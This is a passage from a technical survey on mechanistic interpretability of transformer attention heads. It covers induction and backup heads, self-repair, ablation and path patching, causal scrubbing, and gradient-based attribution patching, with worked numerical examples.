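Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effects on the final answer and got a different result. Induction head 5.5 ranked second among all 144 heads by the damage its removal caused, so the other induction heads do not completely replace it. Restoring 5.5 in a run on a sentence with three different names raised the correct name's lead by only 0.02. An induction head can thus overlap with other induction heads while also depending on components that do different jobs. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an induction,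 duplicate-token or previous-token head interacted negatively, as we would expect if they work in sequence.

Name mover 9.9 shows the opposite pattern. Restoring it raised the lead by 2.575 logits, more than any other head, but removing it lowered the lead by only 0.294. Restoration can therefore reveal overlapping heads without a search through combinations, but it would be a poor way to look for induction heads in this circuit.

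### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation face a similar problem when two causes are each sufficient for an event. Mueller starts from David Lewis's 1973 account, in which an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without it. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, the breakage depends on neither throw. This is called overdetermination, and two active heads combined by OR have the same structure.

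Backup heads are closer to what philosophers call preemption. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had missed. Under Lewis's test, the breaking again does not depend on Suzy's throw, even though her throw caused it. Mueller classes both backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. The mixed behavior of the eight documented backup heads suggests that this classification fits some of them better than others.

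Mueller points out that preempted causes may be easier to find than those involved in overdetermination, because a researcher can remove components that are already known and see what starts to matter. Conditional co-ablation uses this approach. With overdetermination, removing any single component may not reveal where to begin. A perfect backup causes the same difficulty because it hides the effect of removing the main head. In GPT-2 Small, researchers could start from the name movers because those heads have large direct effects on the answer.

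Testing every combination of heads is impractical. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 9 quadrillion sets of eleven. If the three name movers are already known, conditional co-ablation needs only 283 runs over the prompts besides the intact run. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, it took about six minutes on a single GPU. This shortcut depends on starting with the right primary set, and choosing induction heads by their high induction scores does not guarantee that.

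### Telling a specific effect from general damage

Removing many heads can ruin a model's performance without revealing anything about the behavior under study. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the eight documented backups, GPT-2 Small still chose the right name 71% of the time. When they removed the name movers and the top eight AtP* heads instead, accuracy fell to 18%. A search for the most damaging set would therefore have chosen the AtP* heads, even though none of them was a documented backup. For this reason, Gong and colleagues also measured how much each removal changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. Removing the AtP* heads changed those predictions about five times as much as removing the documented backups.

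Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, compared groups of heads that are active together with random groups of the same size. In Pythia-1B, zeroing a group of 25 heads raised the loss on repeated synthetic sequences by 2.69. Zeroing random groups of 25 from the same layers raised it by 1.47 on average, so more than half of the damage was not specific to the chosen heads. In OLMo-1B, zeroing a group of five heads raised the loss by 1.85, compared with 0.60 for random groups. However, the intact model predicted the right token only 1% of the time on that test, so the result is weak evidence about working induction.

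Random groups of equal size are a minimum control. Random heads may be in less important layers, do less damage when removed, or have different abilities, as in the dispute over induction and function vector heads. Xu used only five random groups per test, which makes the estimated spread between groups unreliable. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP parameters, removing a group of 22 heads lowered the loss. The result differed sharply from those for random groups, but a researcher who reported only the size of the difference would have missed that the loss fell instead of rising.

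The choice of measure can make heads appear to interact when their effects only add. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1.5 logits and two heads each contribute 1 logit to that lead. Removing either head leaves the answer ahead by 0.5, but removing both puts it behind by 0.5. Judged by accuracy, the heads look like an OR combination, in which either one is enough. The counts of flipped answers in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* have this weakness, and they also vary between models. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers flipped by the group of heads could not be flipped by any single head. In PaliGemma 3B the share was 35.3%, and one head alone produced 60.3% of the group's effect.

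Raw logits can also be misleading. Zeroing nine heads in Pythia-1B on natural text lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu suggests that later layers rebuilt part of the lost signal. Alternatively, the logits of other tokens may have fallen too, which would leave the probabilities nearly unchanged. Measuring the difference between the correct token's logit and those of other likely tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

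Ratios of joint to single effects need similar care. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small models to reverse or sort sequences and found that removing a set of early components together did 14 times the damage predicted from single removals. This is a striking sign of redundancy, but a ratio can also be large because the single effects are close to zero, so the absolute loss matters too.

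Removing more heads can even do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit with their values on sentences with three different names, which lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by 4.75 logits. Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the right name while the circuit works, but push towards the wrong name once it is removed. A researcher who added heads to a joint ablation one by one could therefore see the damage shrink, even if every added head was useful in the intact model.

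## Cutting paths instead of whole heads

Removing a head cuts every path out of it. An induction head may write directly to the output while also feeding a backup head and a suppressing head, and an ablation measures only the net effect. Path patching changes what one component passes to another along a chosen path and leaves the other paths unchanged. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the output, one connection at a time.

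### The procedure

The researcher picks an original prompt $x$, an altered prompt $x'$, a sender $s$ and a receiver $r$. The sender is the head whose output will change. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream. There are three steps.

1. Run the model on both prompts and record every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered prompt, freezing every other head at its original output. Record what arrives at the receiver and discard the rest of the run.
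3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, let everything after it respond, and measure the change in the output $Y$.

$$\tilde r = r\bigl(x;\ s \leftarrow s(x'),\ \text{other heads frozen}\bigr), \qquad \text{path effect} = Y(x;\ r \leftarrow \tilde r) - Y(x)$$

Freezing the other heads in step 2 keeps the sender from affecting the receiver through them. In step 3 the sender has its original output back, so the change can affect the model's output only through the receiver. Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers and normalization steps between sender and receiver respond to the change, so the paths they measured include those that pass through MLP layers. They averaged each result over more than 200 prompt pairs.

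### Into the induction head's keys

In "kite plum drum kite", the previous-token head marks position 2 with "kite came before". We can test whether the induction head uses this mark to decide where to attend by using "sock plum drum kite" as the altered prompt. The sender is the previous-token head at position 2, which now writes "sock came before", and the receiver is the induction head's key at that position. The query is still "kite", so it no longer matches the key.

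Suppose the induction head's attention to "plum" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and full attention would add 4 logits. The head's contribution then falls from 3.6 to 0.4. If the researcher patches the same change into the head's values instead, the head still attends to position 2 and copies "plum" from there, so its output should change little. Comparing the two paths shows that the previous-token head affects where the induction head attends but has little effect on what it copies.

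*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) calls this two-head account the minimal version of induction and uses path patching on GPT-2 to separate it from more complex interactions. In its example, the prompt "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" leads GPT-2 to assign a much higher probability to "athan" coming next.

Wang and colleagues patched paths into the induction heads' keys in the IOI circuit, at the token after the first "John". Patching the paths from two heads, 4.11 and 2.2, reduced the correct name's lead. Both heads attend mainly to the previous token. Patching paths into the induction heads' queries had no significant effect. GPT-2 shows signs of a second kind of induction that works through queries, but the induction heads do not seem to rely on it for this task.

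Path patching can still miss redundancy. If two previous-token heads write the same information about the preceding token, patching one of them may leave the induction head's match intact. Freezing the second head does not help, because it was already supplying that information before the patch. The researcher has to patch both heads in the same run.

The altered prompt also determines which information the test removes. Wang and colleagues replaced the whole outputs of the circuit's induction and duplicate-token heads, rather than single routes, with outputs from sentences that changed the position signal. The correct name's lead fell by at least 88% as much as when they did the same to the S-inhibition heads, which read from those earlier heads. When the sentences changed the names but kept the positions, the fall was less than 8% as large. The induction heads in this circuit therefore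 mostly pass on *where* the repeated name first appeared, and very little about which name it was. A researcher who changed only the names could have concluded that these heads pass on nothing.

### From the induction head to the output

Freezing later components matters most for the direct path from a head to the output. Suppose an induction head adds 4 to the logit of "plum". A backup head in a later layer makes up half of any shortfall from that 4, and a suppressing head after both subtracts a quarter of their combined contribution. Together, the three heads add 4 + 0 − 1 = 3 in the intact model and 0 + 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 without the induction head.

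| Route along which the induction head's signal is missing | Change in the logit of "plum" |
| --- | --- |
| Straight to the output | −4 |
| Through the backup head | +2 |
| Through the suppressing head | +1 |
| Through the backup head, then the suppressing head | −0.5 |
| All routes (ordinary ablation) | −1.5 |

Ordinary ablation gives a drop of 1.5, which is how much worse the model does without the head. Patching only the direct route gives a drop of 4, because the backup and suppressing heads keep their original outputs. This larger drop measures how much the head contributed directly to "plum" in the intact model.

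A large direct effect doesn't show that the whole signal reached the output. The suppressing head was already canceling 1 of the 4 logits before anyone intervened, so the researcher still has to check what later components do in the normal run.

How much self-repair the method blocks depends on what the researcher freezes. When the receiver is the final residual stream, no other attention head can respond. In Wang and colleagues' version, MLP neurons can still erase less, and the final normalization step can still amplify what remains. Freezing the MLPs and the normalization as well leaves only the direct effect of what the head writes to the residual stream. When the receiver is an induction head's keys, everything after that head runs normally in step 3, so a backup head can still mask the effect unless the researcher freezes it too.

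### Keeping attention patterns fixed

Olsson and colleagues used a pattern-preserving ablation, which cuts every path through which a head affects later heads' attention patterns. They ran the model once and saved all its attention patterns. Then they ran it again with the chosen head's output set to zero and forced every head to use its saved pattern. Later heads still carried different information because their inputs had changed, but they could not change where they attended.

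Fixing the attention patterns prevents a backup head from taking over by attending to a new position. A copy-suppression head also keeps attending to "plum" and suppressing it, even when the prediction it normally responds to is gone. In a model without MLP layers, each head becomes a linear operation once the patterns are fixed. Ignoring normalization, ablating a head then subtracts every term that passes through it from the logits.

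MLP layers break this equivalence, and Olsson and colleagues give two examples. Removing a head might shift the inputs of some neurons and disable them, even though the head had no meaningful role. Or an important MLP mechanism might use two heads but work reasonably well with either one.

Their result for attention-only models is less exposed to self-repair than most knockouts because the induction heads in those models formed in the last layer. No later head could compensate, whether or not the attention patterns were fixed. In their five- and six-layer models with MLP layers, the induction heads formed more in the second-to-last layer, so later components could compensate.

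### Causal scrubbing

Path patching changes one route and keeps the rest. In causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, the researcher instead writes down which inputs to each component matter, then replaces everything else with activations from another text. If the account is complete, the model should predict as well as before.

Redwood Research applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Two heads in the second layer did induction, and one head in the first layer attended mostly to the previous token. The researchers used ordinary web text, but scored only predictions that follow certain tokens, chosen because induction is especially helpful after them. On these, the intact model had a loss of 0.160. Running the two induction heads on an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. The score for a hypothesis is the share of this gap that it recovers:

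$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{0.213 - \text{loss under the hypothesis}}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

The standard account of induction claims that the queries come only from the current token, the values only from the token that the head attends to, and the keys only from the previous-token head looking exactly one token back. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all three together. The combined test recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

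They then revised the account four times:

| What may reach the induction heads | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns taken from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three positions, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the real attention of the previous-token head and three "same-token" heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
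| As in the third row, but for queries the same-token heads always attend to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first revision accounts for many first-layer heads attending partly to the current token regardless of the text, which changes that token's representation predictably. The second allows for longer matches. The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so after "Mrs. Durs" an induction head can match both "D" and "urs" before it copies "ley". The third adds heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token, as one head did with repeated uses of "Democratic".

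The 91% is not clearly a better result than the 86%, since an account that excluded nothing would recover 100% without explaining anything. The account in the last row is stricter because it assumes that attending to an earlier copy of a token amounts to attending to the token itself, yet its recovery is only five points lower.

The standard account is weakest on the queries. Limiting them to the current token recovered only about half of the gap, so these induction heads depend heavily on what first-layer heads bring to the current position. Removing the induction heads could not show this, because it removes all their inputs too. The three restrictions also seem to compound, with each removing a fixed share of the signal the others leave. In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the separate scores (for the standard account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 =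 0.36).

The induction heads are in the last layer, so no later head could compensate for the damage. But this result comes from one small model on a selected set of tokens, and larger models have many more routes that an explanation could leave out.

### Measuring attention instead of the prediction

A researcher can also keep later self-repair from affecting a result by measuring before the repair happens. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) removed one head and looked at where a later induction head attended.

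Simple induction is not enough to solve their task. The prompt consists of random tokens in repeated chunks, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". The token after "c" is "a" in the second chunk and "b" in the third, so a head that attends to whatever followed "c" before will often attend to the wrong token. Over the course of the prompt, some induction heads in later layers of the Qwen2.5 models learned to attend to the token that followed in the right kind of chunk, but those in earlier layers did not.

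To find what guided them, Saanum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each head's output to tell whether the current chunk was the same as the previous one. They use the term "context-matching heads" for heads whose output let the classifiers do this. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they set one of these, head 4 in layer 13, to zero and observed where induction head 3 in layer 14 attended on 84 sequences. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it lost almost all of its preference for those in the right context.

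Final accuracy alone could not have distinguished these two abilities. The heads are also in neighboring layers, so there is no attention layer between them that could have compensated before the measurement.

The removed head attends to the token just before the current one, like a previous-token head. Saanum and colleagues suggest that a chain of such heads carries context forward from more distant tokens. That would explain the loss of context, but not why ordinary induction survived. Perhaps another previous-token head supplied the simple match. Because they removed the whole head, the experiment also doesn't show whether the head's signal reached the induction head's queries or its keys. Path patching could settle this.

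In a broader test, they removed every head whose classifier was more than 85% accurate. The models' predictions became much less accurate, and the induction heads became much worse at attending to the right tokens. Removing equal numbers of randomly chosen heads with low classifier scores did much less harm. The drop in prediction accuracy matters because a change in attention alone might not affect the output.

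Wang and colleagues combined this kind of measurement with path patching. When they patched the route from four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This shows what the route does, as well as how much it matters.

### Fast estimates from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component or connection. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that a 1,024-token prompt gives Chinchilla 70B about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes gradients. For a component with output $n$ on the original prompt and $n'$ on the altered one,

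$$\text{estimated effect} = (n' - n) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial n}$$

Researchers estimate the effect of a single connection by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. This assumes that the model's output responds linearly to the change.

Attention often responds nonlinearly to changes in queries and keys, so a gradient can misestimate their effect. Suppose an induction head chooses between two positions, and the score for "plum" is 6 higher than the other, giving it a weight of 0.998. Altering the key to remove this lead lowers the weight to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of only about 0.015 because the softmax function is almost flat at the starting point. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the softmax exactly for each altered query or key and use gradients only for the rest of the model. For all queries and keys together,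 this takes less compute than two extra runs.

The second correction deals with cancellation between direct and indirect effects, which self-repair produces. Take a head with a direct effect of −4 and an indirect effect of +3.8, so that its total effect is −0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 5%, it gives +3.99, and the estimated total shrinks to −0.01, which drops the head far down the ranking.

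GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, which has the same effect on the estimate as freezing that layer. If $\hat I_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked and the model has $L$ layers, the score is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |\hat I_\ell|$$

averaged over prompt pairs. Suppose the model has four layers, the head is in layer 2, and all the compensation comes from layer 3. Blocking layer 3 gives an estimate of −4, blocking layer 2 gives 0, and blocking layer 1 or layer 4 leaves −0.01. The score is 4.02 / 3 = 1.34, so the head is no longer near the bottom.

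Here GradDrop overstates the total effect, which was only −0.2. That is acceptable if the score is used only to choose which components to test exactly, as Kramár and colleagues intend. But the exact test is ordinary activation patching, which would again give −0.2. GradDrop keeps the search from missing components that patching would detect, but it does not correct for self-repair in the patching result itself.

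To check whether cancellation explains the errors, Kramár and colleagues examined three MLP neurons that plain attribution patching had badly underestimated but GradDrop had not. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, a sign of heavy cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between its indirect effects. For attention components in Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from the softmax correction. GradDrop is slower than plain attribution patching because it needs one backward pass per layer.

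*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) presents GIM, a method meant to estimate what would happen if several interacting parts changed together. GIM targets a kind of self-repair that occurs inside a single head. Suppose "kite plum" has appeared twice, and an induction head divides its attention equally between the two copies of "plum". Lowering the score of one copy moves the attention to the other, and the head's output stays the same.

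The gradient disappears in the same way. Let $a_j$ be the attention score for position $j$, $s_j$ its weight after the softmax, and $g_j$ the effect on the output of giving that position more weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

The two copies of "plum" have the same $g$, so their difference is zero, and every other position has a tiny weight $s_k$. Both scores therefore look irrelevant, although lowering both would remove the copying. GIM flattens the softmax during the backward pass by halving all the scores. If the scores are 5, 5 and 0, the third position's weight rises from 0.3% to 3.9%, so the contrast between "plum" and the alternative contributes more to the gradient.

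GIM also holds the normalization scale fixed and halves gradients where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input, such as queries and keys. Edin and colleagues illustrate the halving with an input of 3, a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5. The product is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting the input to zero removes 180, but the ordinary gradient estimates a drop of 360 because it counts the input twice.

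They found attention self-repair in every input they tested, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. On the MIB benchmark, GIM averaged 2.13 on a measure of how much behavior the selected circuits preserve. The best earlier gradient method that they ran on every task averaged 1.56. Exact patching of each connection did slightly better than GIM on the IOI task in GPT-2, scoring 2.30 to GIM's 2.24. On a second measure, which ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, GIM scored about the same as the earlier gradient method.

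These scores are weak evidence about attention self-repair in particular. In a related test that scored input tokens, Edin and colleagues removed one correction at a time, and removing the one for the flattened softmax usually mattered less than removing either of the others. They also assume that a change reaches all the interacting scores at once, an assumption they call naive. Halving is crude because a component may contribute much more to a head's queries than to its keys.

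### Too many routes, and unnatural mixtures

GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, or 28,512 connections if queries, keys and values are tested separately. On its way through the model, a signal can pass through any one of the 12 heads in each of the 12 layers or skip the layer. That gives 13¹² routes, or about 23 trillion, even without counting MLP layers or token positions. Wang and colleagues avoided testing every route by working backwards and following only the strongest connections. Such a search could miss a route made up of individually weak steps.

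Path patching also creates states that no text would produce. In the "kite" example, the previous-token head writes that "sock" came before "plum", while every other head that recorded "kite" still passes on its original information. The induction head therefore receives contradictory inputs, and its response may reveal little about how it normally works. Freezing adds to the problem because frozen heads behave as if nothing had changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists such unnatural states among the main risks of patching. It recommends testing on new families of prompts and running control interventions that patch unrelated states.

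### Effects that depend on the rest of the model

In the four-route example, the separate effects add up exactly to the effect of ablation because each head's output is proportional to its input. Where the model multiplies signals or passes them through a softmax, the effect of changing one component can depend on the state of the others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that ordinary activation patching results include this dependence but don't show it separately.

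They compare removing a component $M$ (giving it its value from $x'$ in a run on $x$) with restoring it (the reverse). If the rest of the model made no difference, both would give the same effect. The difference between them is the interaction:

$$\text{effect of removal} = \text{effect of restoration} + \text{INT}$$

$$\text{INT} = Y(x) - Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x')$$

An induction head needs both a query for "kite" and a key that says "kite came before". Suppose a match adds 4 to the logit of "plum", and let $M$ be the previous-token head's mark at position 2. The choice of altered prompt then decides what restoration finds:

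| Altered prompt | Effect of removing the mark | Effect of restoring the mark | INT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "sock plum drum kite" | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| "sock plum drum lamp" | 4 | 0 | 4 |

With the second prompt, restoring the mark has no effect because the current token is "lamp", so there is no query for the mark to match. The previous-token head's role has not changed.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern in the IOI circuit when the altered sentences used three different names. Interaction accounted for almost all of the effects of removing induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads. Name mover 9.9 matters far more when restored than when removed, and its interaction was negative, at −2.281 logits.

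They also prove a limit on the size of the interaction. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\Psi$ the function that the rest of the model computes. If $\Psi$ is smooth, then

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|$$

The last factor measures how sharply the function curves. If a researcher freezes every later component and the normalization scale, the output is a plain sum and the curvature is zero, which makes the direct route to the output the easiest to interpret. The route into an induction head's keys passes through a softmax and a product of queries and keys, so an interaction can remain even with every other head frozen.

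Using prompts that differ as little as possible shrinks the interaction, as the formula implies. In GPT-2 Small, the two patching methods' rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.919 when the altered sentence only swapped the two names, and 0.509 when it used three different names. But a swapped sentence still contains a repeated name for the induction heads to detect, so choosing prompts to minimize the interaction can hide the heads under study. All four induction heads fell out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which otherwise ranks second.

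Tests on artificial models may make circuit-finding methods look more reliable than they are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, which researchers use to evaluate these methods. In 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero for every component and input, so success on those models does not show that a method can handle the interactions in trained models.

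It may be better to measure the dependence than to try to remove it. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measured the effects of patching paths in a small network under 3,001 conditions. In one, all the other neurons in a layer were intact, and in the rest, a random selection of them was set to baseline values. This gives each path a range of effects instead of a single one. A researcher could do something similar on a smaller scale for an induction head by measuring the effect of its direct path to the output with its likely backups intact, and again with some of them removed.
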